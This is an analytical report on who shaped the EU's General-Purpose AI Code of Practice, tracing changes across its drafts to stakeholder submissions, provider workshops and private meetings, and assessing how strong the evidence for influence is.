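# Who changed the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice? Tracing the drafts to stakeholder input

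## What is the Code of Practice, and how was it written?

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary set of commitments that AI developers can sign to show that they comply with the European Union's AI Act. Thirteen independent experts wrote it, releasing drafts on 14 November 2024, 19 December 2024 and 11 March 2025. The European Commission, the EU's executive, published the final text on 10 July 2025. AI companies, civil society groups, rightsholders, academics and governments commented during the drafting, and the text changed a good deal between versions.

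### What the law asks of model providers

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, came into force on 1 August 2024. One part of it regulates general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and be built into many different products. The duties fall on the provider, which is the company or body that develops such a model and places it on the EU market.

Article 53(1) gives every provider four duties. The provider must keep technical documentation about the model and show it on request to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules (point (a)). It must give companies that build on the model ("downstream providers" in the Act) the information they need to understand and integrate it (point (b)). It must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including with rights reservations, which are statements, often machine-readable, by which rightsholders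 forbid text and data mining of their works (point (c)). It must also publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content it used for training (point (d)). Providers of free and open-source models can be exempt from the first two duties, unless the model carries systemic risk.

Systemic risk is the Act's term for large-scale risks specific to the most advanced models. According to the European Commission's questions and answers on the Code, such a risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models, and must have a significant impact on the EU market. Because that definition changes as the technology advances, the Act adds a numerical test. It presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps).

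Article 55 of the Act also requires providers of these models to evaluate them, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models with adequate cybersecurity. *The European Union's AI code of practice* (Marcelin and Apraxine, 2025), a briefing for members of the European Parliament, describes these duties as high-level obligations that providers could meet by different technical means, and the Code as guidance on those means.

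Article 56 of the Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces on its website, lists what a code has to cover. The list includes ways of keeping documentation up to date, the level of detail in the training summary, the type and nature of the systemic risks, and the procedures for assessing and managing those risks in proportion to their severity and probability. The systemic risks and the training summary shaped the later disputes. The Act left the drafters to identify the systemic risks, so it was still undecided which ones providers must assess when drafting began. But the AI Office wrote the template for the training summary separately, in parallel with the Code, and the chairs had no final say over it.

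The same Article deals with participation, and its wording is uneven. The AI Office "may invite" all providers and the relevant national authorities to take part in drawing up a code, whereas civil society, industry, academia and other stakeholders "may support the process". Nobody had a right to a seat. The law did put model providers and governments a step closer to the table than everyone else, before anyone had written a line. (The EU has since amended the AI Act through a simplification law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) summarises. The drafters worked under the original Act.)

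### What a signature does

A provider that signs the Code, called a Signatory, can use it to demonstrate compliance with Articles 53 and 55. The Commission promises to focus its enforcement on whether Signatories follow the Code, which should mean less paperwork and more predictability for them. The AI Office also undertook to treat Signatories that had not yet fully implemented the Code as acting in good faith during the first year after the rules began to apply on 2 August 2025. From 2 August 2026, the Commission enforces the obligations with fines. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

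Signing the Code gives no immunity, because the final text states that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance" with the Act. This wording comes from the unofficial website where one of the thirteen experts reproduces the Code (Zacherl, 2025, *Code of Practice*). The second and third drafts contained nearly identical sentences, so the negotiations did not weaken this limit. The reservation goes further for copyright, because a Signatory that follows the copyright chapter may still be infringing copyright, and the courts decide whether it is.

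A provider can refuse to sign the Code without breaking the law, but it has the same duties under the Act and must show by other means that it meets them. The Commission insists that the Code creates no obligations beyond the Act, although Marcelin and Apraxine report that some providers and other large technology companies thought several of its measures did.

Before the Code could have these effects, the AI Office and the AI Board, a body of Member State representatives, had to assess whether it was adequate. They published a positive assessment on 1 August 2025. The Commission can go further by adopting an implementing act, which would give the Code general validity throughout the EU. In its July 2024 call for participants, the Commission warned that it planned to write common rules itself if the Code failed the assessment, so the drafters and the companies knew from the outset that failure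 would likely lead to such rules.

### The chairs and the AI Office

Everyone the AI Office admitted to the process belonged to a plenary, which met online and split into four working groups. Participants could join as many groups as they liked. Each group had one or two chairs and at least two vice-chairs, for a total of thirteen people across the four groups. The AI Office selected them from independent experts who had applied. Below, "the chairs" means all thirteen.

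| Working group | Subject | Chair or co-chairs | Vice-chairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Transparency and copyright | Nuria Oliver, Alexander Peukert | Rishi Bommasani, Céline Castets-Renard |
| 2 | Risk assessment for systemic risk | Matthias Samwald | Marta Ziosi, Alexander Zacherl |
| 3 | Technical risk mitigation for systemic risk | Yoshua Bengio | Daniel Privitera, Nitarshan Rajkumar |
| 4 | Governance risk mitigation for systemic risk | Marietje Schaake | Anka Reuel, Markus Anderljung |

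Nine of the thirteen chairs and vice-chairs worked on rules for what they expected to be a small number of models. The other four worked in Group 1, whose rules apply to far more companies. Oliver and Bommasani worked on transparency, and Peukert and Castets-Renard worked on copyright.

Official descriptions differ on how much freedom the chairs had. The Commission's call gave them the job of "synthesising submissions" from the consultation and the plenary, which sounds clerical. *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (European Commission, 2024) likewise presented each draft as a reflection of stakeholders' views. The chairs described a larger role for themselves in *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald et al., 2024). They wrote that the AI Office had picked them for their expertise and independence, and that they also drew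 on research, international approaches and industry practice. On that account, a new provision might come from a submission, the literature or the chairs' own judgment.

The AI Office ran the consultation, checked who was eligible, appointed the chairs, coordinated the discussions and documented their outcomes. In the second draft, the chairs also credited it with "organisational support and legal advice". The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2025) omits that line from the corresponding list, but the advice may have continued. The chairs were still relying on the AI Office in March 2025, for instance for information that seemed to confirm their assumption that few models would carry systemic risk.

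The AI Office would also help assess the finished Code and then enforce it, so a chair who wanted the text approved had good reason to listen to the Office's lawyers, whether or not they put their objections in writing. Their advice could have changed a provision without appearing in the submissions.

Between the first and second drafts, the chairs presented their work to national experts on 27 November 2024, to the AI Board on 10 December and to a working group of the European Parliament on 11 December. In each drafting round, the chairs also met model providers in workshops closed to the other participants.

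### Three drafts in four months

The AI Act set a deadline of 2 May 2025 for the Code. The chairs published all three drafts between mid-November and mid-March, then missed the deadline by ten weeks.

| Stage | Opened or published | Comments closed | Time for comments | Written responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultation | 30 July 2024 | 18 September 2024 | 7 weeks | 427 |
| First draft | 14 November 2024 | 28 November 2024 | 2 weeks | 354 |
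| Second draft | 19 December 2024 | 15 January 2025 | 27 days, over the holidays | 336 |
| Third draft | 11 March 2025 | 30 March 2025 | 19 days | No separate figure; probably about 480 or more |
| Final text | 10 July 2025 | No comment round | None | None |

The AI Office extended the consultation's original 10 September deadline by eight days, according to the questionnaire that COMMUNIA, an association that campaigns for the public domain, posted with its answers. The counts of 427, 354 and 336 come from the chairs.

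The number of responses to the third draft can only be estimated from a total. CEPIC's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a post by an association of picture agencies, reproduces the AI Office's farewell message to participants, which gives a total of more than 1,600 responses "across three drafting iterations". The 2024 consultation and the first two drafts together drew 1,117. If the total includes the consultation, the third draft drew about 480 responses or more. If it covers only the drafts, which is the literal reading, the third draft drew more than 900. The lower figure seems likelier, because 900 would be nearly three times the roughly 350 responses that each of the first two drafts drew. The chairs also counted the consultation as a round of feedback when they introduced the third draft.

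After comments on the first draft closed, the chairs had only three weeks to read 354 submissions and publish a new text. They warned that feedback included in the second draft might be removed again, and said of unchanged passages that "we simply may not have addressed these aspects yet". An unchanged provision in December 2024 is therefore poor evidence that the chairs had rejected a request to change it.

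The chairs took longer over the third draft. The Commission had announced it for the week of 17 February, but it appeared about three weeks after that, nearly eight weeks after comments on the second draft closed. The final text took more than three months, during which governments and companies pressed their own demands. The chairs published no further drafts in that time, so outsiders can only compare the March draft with the final July text.

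### A thousand participants, or fourteen hundred?

The Commission has given different totals for the number of people involved. Almost 1,000 organisations and individuals had applied by early September 2024, according to the European Commission's *AI Office received strong interest for participation* (2024), and nearly 1,000 participants joined the opening plenary on 30 September. The Commission used "around 1000" for the second and third drafts and "over 1,000 stakeholders" in its press release on the final text, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). But the figure is "1400+" in both the AI Office's farewell message of the same day and the Commission's questions and answers.

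Both numbers can be right if the first is the size of the plenary at the start and the second includes everyone who took part at any stage from July 2024, including Member State representatives. The 427 consultation responses would account for most of the gap if the Commission added them, but it has not explained how it counted. Marcelin and Apraxine say the nearly 1,400 took part in the first round of drafting, which is hard to reconcile with the Commission's figures from that autumn.

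Either total is too large for tracing influence. The plenary had about 1,000 members and submitted 354 written responses to the first draft, so roughly a third of members responded if each response came from a different member. A single response might represent one academic or a trade association with hundreds of members.

### From 21 Commitments to three chapters

The chairs reorganised the Code with each new draft. The first draft had goals, measures and sub-measures. The second replaced these with Commitments (general promises), Measures (the steps that fulfil them) and key performance indicators (ways of checking that a provider has taken the steps). Of its 21 Commitments, one covered documentation, one covered copyright and 19 were for providers of models with systemic risk.

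The third draft had 18 Commitments, three fewer than the second draft. Two were the same Commitments for all providers as before, and 16 were for systemic risk. The list of systemic risks and the collection of evidence no longer had their own Commitments. Two others, on evaluating risks and on deciding whether to develop and release a model, became a single Commitment on whether the risks are acceptable. The chairs also dropped the performance indicators, told stakeholders not to expect them back, and said they had sharpened the reporting Commitments instead.

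The final text has 12 Commitments, one on transparency, one on copyright and ten on safety and security. Marcelin and Apraxine count 40 Measures beneath them. The number of Commitments fell from 21 to 18 to 12, but much of the drop came from moving duties under other headings. Notifying the AI Office, for example, was a separate Commitment in March. By July it had become a Measure under the Commitments on the Safety and Security Framework (a provider's written policy for handling systemic risk) and the Model Report (which shows how the provider applied that policy to one model). Outside assessors and protection against retaliation also lost their separate Commitments, and in those cases the content changed as well. The total is therefore a bad measure of how far the chairs weakened the Code, since a duty can lose its separate Commitment without being weakened, and can also be weakened while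 keeping it.

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* also describes the July text as having "three separately authored chapters": Transparency, Copyright, and Safety and Security. The third draft had already put the three subjects into separate files, but under one opening statement and one set of principles that all thirteen chairs signed. Because the final chapters were written separately, questions about a change to the copyright rules are for Peukert and Castets-Renard, and Bengio's name on the Code is not evidence that he worked on that change. Companies could also sign individual chapters. The Commission lists 21 providers that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the Act's transparency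 and copyright requirements.

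## What would show that a submission changed the text?

A submission changed the Code if the text would have been different without it. Nobody can rerun the drafting with one company or rightsholder group missing, so the evidence is always indirect. Much of it is weaker than it looks, because with more than 300 written responses to each of the first two drafts, almost any change will have followed somebody's request.

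### Grades of evidence

The best evidence is the chairs' account of why they changed something, because they read the submissions and wrote the text. In the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, they added notes headed "Explanation of changes", which often mention the comments they were answering. The evidence is strong if the chairs gave a request as their reason and the text changed as requested between the two drafts.

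The chairs' own account of a change can still mislead. The Code is voluntary, so the chairs needed companies to sign it and had some reason to show that they had listened. Their notes are also imprecise about what changed. They wrote that they had "added" the reporting of near misses (events that almost became serious incidents) as something Signatories are encouraged to do. But *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2024) had already committed Signatories to set up processes for reporting near misses, so the change weakened an existing commitment. In their note on publishing Model Reports, the chairs presented permission to black out sensitive commercial information as a concession to providers, but the first draft had already given that permission in almost the same words. The real concession was that companies could instead publish a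 model card or system card, the shorter documents they usually release with a model.

New wording that matches a submission is moderate evidence, provided the wording is distinctive, such as an unusual definition or a number that appears nowhere else. But respondents quote the draft they are commenting on, so a phrase in a company's paper may have come from the chairs, or both may have copied a third text. For example, in Measure 13.4 of the second draft, the chairs asked companies to disclose whether outsiders would have a say in decisions to release a model, and cited the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a set of pledges by AI companies. A company that proposed similar language would only have been repeating a public promise. When companies share wording with each other, as Google and Microsoft did in their papers, a match cannot show which of them the chairs listened to.

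A request made before a change is, on its own, weak evidence that the request caused it. ACT | The App Association, a trade group for app developers, published its response to the survey on the first draft, the AI Office's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024). It asked for ready-made templates to spare small companies paperwork. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, released in March 2025, included a Model Documentation Form, which lets providers record the necessary information in one place. The timing is consistent with ACT's influence, but the chairs had themselves asked in the first draft what a standard template could look like and how it might cut costs for smaller providers. Their question concerned models with systemic risk, whereas the form belongs to the transparency rules for all providers, so the question doesn't prove that the form was already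 planned. It does show that the drafters were considering templates before ACT responded.

Testimony and leaked papers are the hardest to grade, and on their own they rank lowest. A leaked lobbying paper shows what a company asked for and when, but so does a published one. A participant's account of why the text changed could be much stronger evidence, but most participants have an interest in the answer. Lobbyists want their members to think the lobbying worked. Campaigners who lost an argument may blame industry pressure, and officials would rather say that they applied the law. Such an account deserves more weight if the drafts support it or if a witness with the opposite interest agrees.

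A change with none of this behind it stays unattributed, however convenient it was for somebody.

### Other explanations to rule out

The AI Office's reading of the law could also have changed the text. The public mostly couldn't see the Office's advice to the chairs, but some of it appears in an information box in the second draft, next to the list of systemic risks. The Office wrote that systemic risk has to mean the same thing for every provider, including those that never sign the Code, and that parts of the list might therefore belong in the Office's own guidelines. If the chairs had then moved the list out of the Code, companies that disliked it would have looked influential even if their submissions had played no part.

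Sometimes the new wording comes directly from the Act. In the second draft, the chairs gave providers two weeks to notify the AI Office of a planned training run above the Act's computing threshold. Their provision in the first draft had no such deadline, but Article 52(1) of the Act did, and they had printed that article directly above the provision.

Simplification could also explain a change, mainly from the third draft on, when the chairs listed streamlining and simplifying the Code among their main aims. A duty that disappeared in March 2025 may have been cut because a company objected to it or because it overlapped with another passage. Checking the rest of the text for the duty can help separate these explanations. If the duty was only moved, its disappearance from the original passage is not evidence that lobbying removed it.

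When several groups ask for the same thing, the request may have mattered even though no single group did. The chairs wrote that "a variety of stakeholders" had wanted the Code to repeat the main duties in the EU's whistleblowing directive. If any one of them had stayed silent, the chairs would presumably have heard the request from the others, so the credit belongs to the shared request rather than to any one group.

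The chairs' own judgment is harder to separate out because it is mixed into nearly everything else. For example, some respondents complained that the first draft was too vague about protecting a model's weights, the files that contain what it has learned, from theft. The chairs then set a specific standard, level 3 on a scale from the research organisation RAND, which they described as protection against highly motivated and well-resourced non-state attackers. The complaints explain why the chairs set a standard, but not why they chose level 3, which they said was the level "we believe to be appropriate".

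The chairs would probably have made some changes anyway. They admitted that the first draft was "light in detail", promised more detail, and included open questions in the text. They asked which cybersecurity standards should apply, how burdensome it would be to publish reports on models, and whether they could lighten that burden. A respondent who then called for more detail on security, or less work on publication, was responding to points the chairs had already raised.

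The requests were also easy to predict. In *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, an analysis of the first draft for the Washington think tank CSIS, Laura Caroli expected providers to call many of the measures too burdensome and civil society to press for stricter ones. The chairs could have predicted this too, and they had little time to make changes after the comments arrived, so they may have started adjusting the text beforehand.

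### What the chairs said about their own changes

The second draft contains 19 explanations of changes, all listed in the table below. The direction of each change comes from the chairs' own account for Commitments 3, 4 and 6 to 10, and from a comparison of the first two drafts for the rest.

| Provision in the second draft | Who asked, according to the chairs | Main change | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
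| 3. List of systemic risks | No request mentioned | Adds the criteria used to choose the risks | More detail |
| 4. Safety and Security Framework | "Some respondents" | Clarifies the scope and gathers scattered duties | More detail |
| 5. Model Report | "Some respondents" | Drops the duty to send the AI Office the same report the company uses internally | Eased |
| 6. Risk assessment over a model's life | No request mentioned | Sets milestones, avoids unnecessary paperwork | Mixed |
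| 7–9. Identifying, analysing and evaluating risks | No request mentioned | Follows existing risk-management standards | More detail |
| 10. Evidence collection | Unnamed requests | Defines key terms, lightens the load on small companies | Mixed |
| 11. Safety mitigations | "Some respondents" | Lists mitigations to consider, none of them compulsory | More detail |
| 12. Security mitigations | Unnamed feedback | Sets a specific level of protection | Tightened |
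| 13. Development and deployment decisions | Unnamed feedback | Adds staged release; states that no outside approval is needed | Mixed |
| 14. Responsibility within the company | "Stakeholder feedback" | Allows for different company structures, adds indicators | Mixed |
| 15. Review of the Framework | "Stakeholder feedback" | Replaces a yearly review with six-monthly ones | Tightened |
| 16.1. External assessment before release | Providers; unnamed others on the opposite side | Limits the duty to specified cases | Eased |
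| 16.2. External assessment after release | "Few respondents objected" | Turns protection for outside testers from an example into a duty | Tightened |
| 17. Serious incidents | Unnamed respondents | Explains what to report; makes near misses voluntary | Mixed |
| 18. Whistleblowing | "A variety of stakeholders" | Restates the main duties of the EU directive | More detail |
| 19.1. Notice of large training runs | Providers | Exempts models not meant for the EU market | Eased |
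| 19.4. Due date of the Model Report | Providers | Moves the date from before release to release | Eased |
| 20. Documentation | No request mentioned | Removes overlap with the general documentation duty | More detail |
| 21. Publication | Providers | Accepts model or system cards instead of full reports | Eased |

The chairs named providers as a source of the feedback in four of the notes. Eleven notes refer to respondents, stakeholders or feedback without identifying a group, and four mention no request. The chairs did not name civil society, rightsholders, academics or governments in any of them. All four provisions where the chairs named providers became easier to comply with, and they named no group for the three that became stricter.

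That is suggestive, but it doesn't measure who had the most influence. The chairs had to mention providers in any note meant to reassure them. Campaigners or academics may well have prompted some of the eleven unattributed notes, including those about stricter rules. The chairs also didn't need to explain requests they had rejected, so the notes are a poor guide to whose requests failed. The notes do include one refusal. Some respondents worried that having to estimate a training run's computing power in advance would be an extra obligation. The chairs kept the estimate, reasonably arguing that nobody starts such an expensive run without one.

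The verb "clarify" in these notes needs particular care, because the chairs used it both for a change that made companies review their Frameworks twice as often and for one that gave them longer to submit their Model Reports.

Every Commitment on systemic risk has at least one note. The transparency and copyright Commitments, which belong to Group 1, have none, and that group's chairs gave no written reasons for any of their changes in the second draft. Caroli noticed that copyright was the only section of the first draft without open questions, so outsiders cannot tell which changes its drafters were already considering. Unless the chairs explained their changes elsewhere, a claim about who changed the copyright rules can be rated moderate at best.

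The chairs did not continue this practice in the third draft, whose Commitments carry no such notes. In the opening statement, they credited feedback with "substantial changes" and directed readers to a website with two FAQs and an explainer, which they said were meant to make the Code more accessible. They did not present these as a record of who had asked for what. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025) also attributes the improvements to feedback on the second draft as a whole. In July, the chairs of the Safety and Security chapter opened it by introducing themselves and the chapter's purpose, in a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*. The final text has no provision-by-provision explanations either. So the strongest kind of evidence mostly covers only the five weeks between the first and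 second drafts.

### What the survey recorded, and what is public

The AI Office collected written comments on the first draft through an online form that runs to 57 pages when blank. Respondents identified themselves as belonging to one of eleven categories, among them model providers, rightsholder organisations, civil society and Member State representatives. They could then rate each measure and sub-measure they cared about by choosing one of four statements:

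- it should be removed in its entirety
- it should be substantially edited or clarified
- it should be lightly edited or clarified
- it is close to where it needs to be

The ratings had no option for making a measure stricter. A safety researcher who found a rule far too weak and a company that found it far too strong would both have had to choose "substantially edited". The chairs could therefore see from the ratings which measures people were unhappy with, but except where people called outright for removal, they had to read the free text to learn which direction to move in.

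For most measures, the form had three text boxes where respondents could explain their rating, suggest improvements and propose a performance indicator. Each box held 2,000 characters for transparency and copyright, but only 500 (about 80 words) for most of the systemic-risk measures, which left little room to propose alternative legal wording and argue for it. Respondents could upload up to five pages of supporting documents, but the version of the form that ACT filled in included a warning to repeat the content in the text boxes if they wanted the chairs to engage with it. The chairs may therefore never have received a long position paper as published on an organisation's website, which is another reason for caution when its wording resembles the Code's.

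The AI Office asked only providers which transparency items would cost them most and which they would rather not have made public, so providers who complained about cost or disclosure were again answering a question. It asked respondents generally which safety and security mitigations they considered disproportionately burdensome and which essential.

A breakdown of the answers by category would settle many arguments about influence, but the AI Office promised respondents confidentiality, so outsiders mostly have to rely on what people chose to publish. ACT posted its completed form, and Brundage posted his comments on his blog as *Feedback on the Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Hugging Face's *EU AI Act* (2025), published the week the third draft came out, gave the view of a company that hosts open models. These few are a skewed sample of several hundred, because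 people publish when they want others to see what they asked for, and a company with an unpopular request has good reason to keep it confidential.

A published submission may also differ from the one the chairs received. Bryson (2025), in *Feedback on version 3, GPAI Code of Practice*, praised the copyright section as "excellent practice". She later added that someone had told her it was a disaster, and linked to a joint statement by authors and other rightsholders. Her post is open about the additions, but organisations could have revised their papers without saying so.

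### A worked example: when is the Model Report due?

The first draft required providers to write a Safety and Security Report, which the chairs later renamed the Model Report. Its Sub-Measure 20.3 committed Signatories to send these reports to the AI Office "ahead of the decisions they pertain to", particularly before placing a new model on the market. Measure 19.4 of the second draft required Signatories to send the report "by the time they place" the model on the market.

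The chairs explained the change in a short note. Providers had worried that submitting a report to the AI Office might imply that they needed its approval before release. The chairs wrote that, to address this, they had "clarified" that the report was due at market placement and not before.

The comparison shows that the change was substantive. The first draft already clearly put the report before the decision. The second draft let a company meet its commitment by sending the report on the day of release. A clarification would have left the date alone and added a sentence saying that no approval was necessary. The chairs could have written one, as they did in Measure 13.4, which states that describing outside input into release decisions "does not require such involvement or authorisation".

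The second draft also narrowed the duty in a way that the note on the due date does not mention. Under the first draft, companies had to write a report on any model with systemic risk that they developed, both at appropriate points during development and before release. They had to send each report to the AI Office before deciding to continue development or release the model. Under the second draft, they had to write a report only for each such model that they placed on the EU market. The AI Office would no longer receive a report before a company decided to continue developing a model, and would receive none about a model kept off the EU market.

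The providers' fear had some basis. In the first draft, the chairs asked for reports in advance and wrote that companies should describe when their decisions would "require authorisation from external actors", such as the AI Office. This did not create a licensing system, but a company lawyer could reasonably have read it as a step towards one. The chairs retreated on both points in the second draft, and they recorded the same worry about approval in their note on external assessment.

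The evidence that providers' objections changed the date is strong. The chairs named the group and its concern, the text changed to meet that concern, and a neighbouring provision changed in the same direction. The main alternative explanation is the AI Office's legal advice. Article 55 of the Act, as the chairs reproduced it in the second draft, contains no approval step, so the Office's lawyers could have objected to anything resembling one without prompting from companies. They may have done so, but the chairs gave the providers' concern as their reason, and there is no sign of a separate legal objection on this point.

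The evidence does not show which providers complained, whether they did so in the survey or in a workshop, or whether any of them proposed the new date. The note describes a worry about approval, and the chairs may have come up with the solution themselves. They kept a weaker version of the old rule by encouraging Signatories to share the report two weeks before release, but a company that ignored this would break no commitment, and the AI Office might then first see the report on the day the model came out.

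## Who could reach the drafters, and how?

The providers who objected to sending Model Reports early could have said so in the survey or a working group, like anyone else in the plenary. They could also have told the chairs directly in workshops that civil society groups and rightsholders could not attend. Governments and members of the European Parliament (MEPs) had their own meetings, and some organisations spoke privately with individual chairs.

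### The channels

The European Commission opened the first plenary only to eligible stakeholders who signed up by 25 August 2024, less than four weeks after it issued the call and in the middle of the summer holidays. How participants could then reach the chairs depended on who they were.

| Channel | Who could use it | When | What it allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written survey | Everyone in the plenary | After each of the three drafts | Rating measures and explaining the ratings |
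| Working groups | Everyone in the plenary | November 2024, January and March 2025 | Answering polls, submitting questions, applying to speak |
| Provider workshops | Invited model providers | Four rounds from October 2024 to March 2025, and another in early July | Discussing the content with the chairs |
| AI Board and its group on general-purpose models | Member States | From November 2024 | Meeting the chairs, later assessing the Code |
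| Parliament's working group on the AI Act | MEPs | From October 2024 | Hearing from the chairs |
| Civil society workshop | Civil society organisations | Once, after the third draft | Discussing the content with the chairs |
| Individual meetings | Whoever obtained one | Throughout the drafting | Talking to one chair |

Providers got workshops because the Code is mainly addressed to them, according to the European Commission's *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers in Code of Practice* (2024). The discussions followed Chatham House rules, under which participants may use what they hear but not reveal who said it. The regulatory news service MLex reported in *AI model providers to begin workshop discussions on EU code of practice* that the AI Office had invited OpenAI, Google and Meta, among others, to the first workshop on 23 October 2024. MLex's *AI model providers quizzed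 ahead of EU code of practice's first draft* reports that providers also faced questions about their best practices.

All this happened before the chairs had published any text. The European Commission later named the October workshop and the public consultation as bases for the first draft. Comparing the drafts cannot reveal anything providers achieved at the workshop, because there is no text earlier than the first draft.

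Governments could reach the chairs through the AI Board, and a national parliament could at least write to the Commission. The French Senate sent an opinion, largely about copyright. In its reply, the European Commission (2025) said it had passed the opinion to the experts before they finished the Code.

MEPs had regular briefings. Their working group first met on 24 October 2024, and its co-chair reported to committee every month from January to May 2025, according to the European Parliament. But briefings are poorly suited to negotiating wording, and MEPs also wrote letters. In March 2025, several of the Act's negotiators protested to the Commission's executive vice-president for technology that the third draft had made some risks optional (*Letter to Virkkunen about AI code*, 2025).

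The private meetings are the hardest channel to trace, but Goethe University Frankfurt's *List of meetings held by Professor Peukert* is a good record for one of the thirteen experts, the co-chair responsible for copyright. In the six weeks after comments on the second draft closed, Peukert discussed the draft with at least six AI companies: OpenAI, Adobe, Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and Midjourney. He also discussed it with the picture agency Getty Images, the German press agency dpa, the Open Future Foundation and a group of copyright scholars.

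His meetings on the third draft were more evenly spread. He spoke to OpenAI, Hugging Face and Alibaba, to a confederation of music publishers, an association of scientific publishers and dpa, and to business groups such as Germany's Bitkom. OpenAI and dpa each had one meeting on the second draft and one on the third.

The list doesn't show who asked for each meeting, so AI companies' larger share of the early meetings may only mean that they asked more often. But nearly all of these meetings took place after the written comment period had closed, so a company or publisher that got one could still argue its case when an organisation that had only the survey could not.

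### The April 2025 investigation

The most detailed account of unequal access is *Coded for Privileged Access*, which Corporate Europe Observatory published with LobbyControl on 30 April 2025. Both groups campaign against corporate influence over politics and wanted a stricter Code. They interviewed insiders, some of them anonymous, and analysed lobbying papers, including confidential ones that Google and Microsoft had sent to Member States. Those papers also show that companies could try to reach the drafters indirectly, by lobbying governments that sat on the AI Board.

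The investigators found 15 US companies on a reported list of organisations invited to the provider workshops, nearly half of the total. These included Google, Microsoft, Meta, Apple, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic. European companies such as Mistral AI were also on the list, which doesn't show who attended or spoke. None of the some 350 other organisations the investigators counted in the process could attend these workshops. They included civil society groups and academics, but also European corporations and smaller firms.

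In the working groups, participants submitted questions in advance through Slido, an online polling tool, and others upvoted them. The AI Office normally considered the ten most popular, but sources told the investigators that it sometimes avoided controversial ones. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, a free-expression group, said participants could otherwise only react with emojis. The European Commission described the November 2024 meetings more favourably, as a chance to give verbal feedback and question the chairs. Both accounts could be true if only participants with a speaking slot could talk, and Corporate Europe Observatory mentions such slots. It adds that participants sometimes had to apply for one before receiving the document they wanted to discuss.

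Everyone was short of time, but a company with a large policy team could cope better than a charity with one or two people covering the whole process. According to the investigation, the delayed third draft arrived without notice. The European Writers' Council, a federation of authors' organisations, called the procedure "rushed" in a private complaint to Virkkunen. The federation's secretary general, Nicole Pfister Fetz, wanted to find allies but could not get a full list of individual participants, so she wrote down the names she saw on screen and looked them up later.

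The missing minutes matter most for tracing influence. The Commission promised in October 2024, and again in December, to give all plenary participants high-level minutes of the provider workshops. The investigators' sources said that participants never received them. These sources are unnamed, but any participant who had the minutes could easily have contradicted the claim. For a later code on labelling AI-generated content, the Commission published working group minutes and a participant list on its website.

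The evidence for the investigation's claims varies in strength. The Commission announced the provider workshops, so there is no dispute that they existed. The description of the working groups comes partly from named participants who had reason to be unhappy with the outcome. One of them, the European Writers' Council, confirmed in *EWC raises concerns of the Code of Practice procedures* (2025) that it had spoken to the investigators, so its criticism is not a second, independent source. The investigators' larger conclusion, that big technology companies used their access to weaken the Code, is an interpretation. For specific changes, such as those on discrimination and copyright, they compared lobbying papers with the drafts.

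The Commission rejected the charge of favouritism. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier told Kroet, in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*, that nobody had received "structural favouring" and that all participants had the same opportunity to engage "through the same channels". This is true of the survey and the working groups but not of the whole process, because the Commission had itself announced extra workshops for providers.

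### Outnumbered, or better connected?

Google had complained of the opposite problem, telling the Commission in a private meeting in January 2025 that other stakeholders "heavily outweighed" model developers. Corporate Europe Observatory dismisses this, a little too hastily, as a superficial reading. If 15 companies were nearly half of the invited providers, there were just over 30 providers, against some 350 other organisations. Being outnumbered was a real disadvantage where votes decided which questions the chairs would consider. But Google left out the workshops, where the other 350 had no votes, and treated everyone who was not a provider as an opponent, although many of the European companies in the plenary presumably shared some of its objections.

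There is a reasonable case for giving the regulated companies direct access. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that the Act gives them the leading role. Developers also know things the chairs needed to know, such as how they test models and what a measure would cost them. A voluntary code is of little use if no developer will sign it. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain told the investigators that the arrangement could be seen as a compromise in which the AI Office included civil society, which the Act did not require, and gave providers direct access in return.

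These reasons for meeting providers don't explain why civil society, which had long requested a workshop of its own, had to wait until the spring of 2025 to get one. When the European Commission announced in March that the chairs planned extra workshops for civil society and for companies that build on the models, providers had already had several. Van der Geest said the chairs or officials told participants at the civil society workshop that "there would only be minor changes possible". If she is right, the timing did more harm than the number of meetings, because objections to the Code's basic design had their best chance in the autumn.

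Signatories still have a forum with the AI Office, the GPAI Signatory Taskforce, which met for the fourth time on 17 July 2026 to discuss how to carry out particular measures, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*.

### The consultants

The AI Office also hired outside help. It gave a contract to support the drafting to the French consultancy Wavestone, the Italian consultancy Intellera and the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank. All three had ties to companies that the Code would cover, as Corporate Europe Observatory documents:

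- Wavestone had announced in 2023 that it would help French companies adopt Microsoft's Copilot, and won a Microsoft partner award at the end of 2024, while it was working for the AI Office.
- Intellera had belonged since April 2024 to Accenture, which described itself as a key partner of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, among others.
- CEPS counted Apple, Amazon's cloud business, Google, Meta and Microsoft among its corporate members, who pay €15,000 to €30,000 a year.

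According to insiders, the consultants managed stakeholder relations and communications, collected questions to prepare for meetings, and reviewed or summarised written submissions for the drafters. This last task is sensitive because the chairs had little time to read hundreds of responses. If they relied on summaries, whoever wrote them could make a request prominent or leave it out. However, nobody has presented an example of a slanted summary, and Wavestone would not say which tasks the consultants performed.

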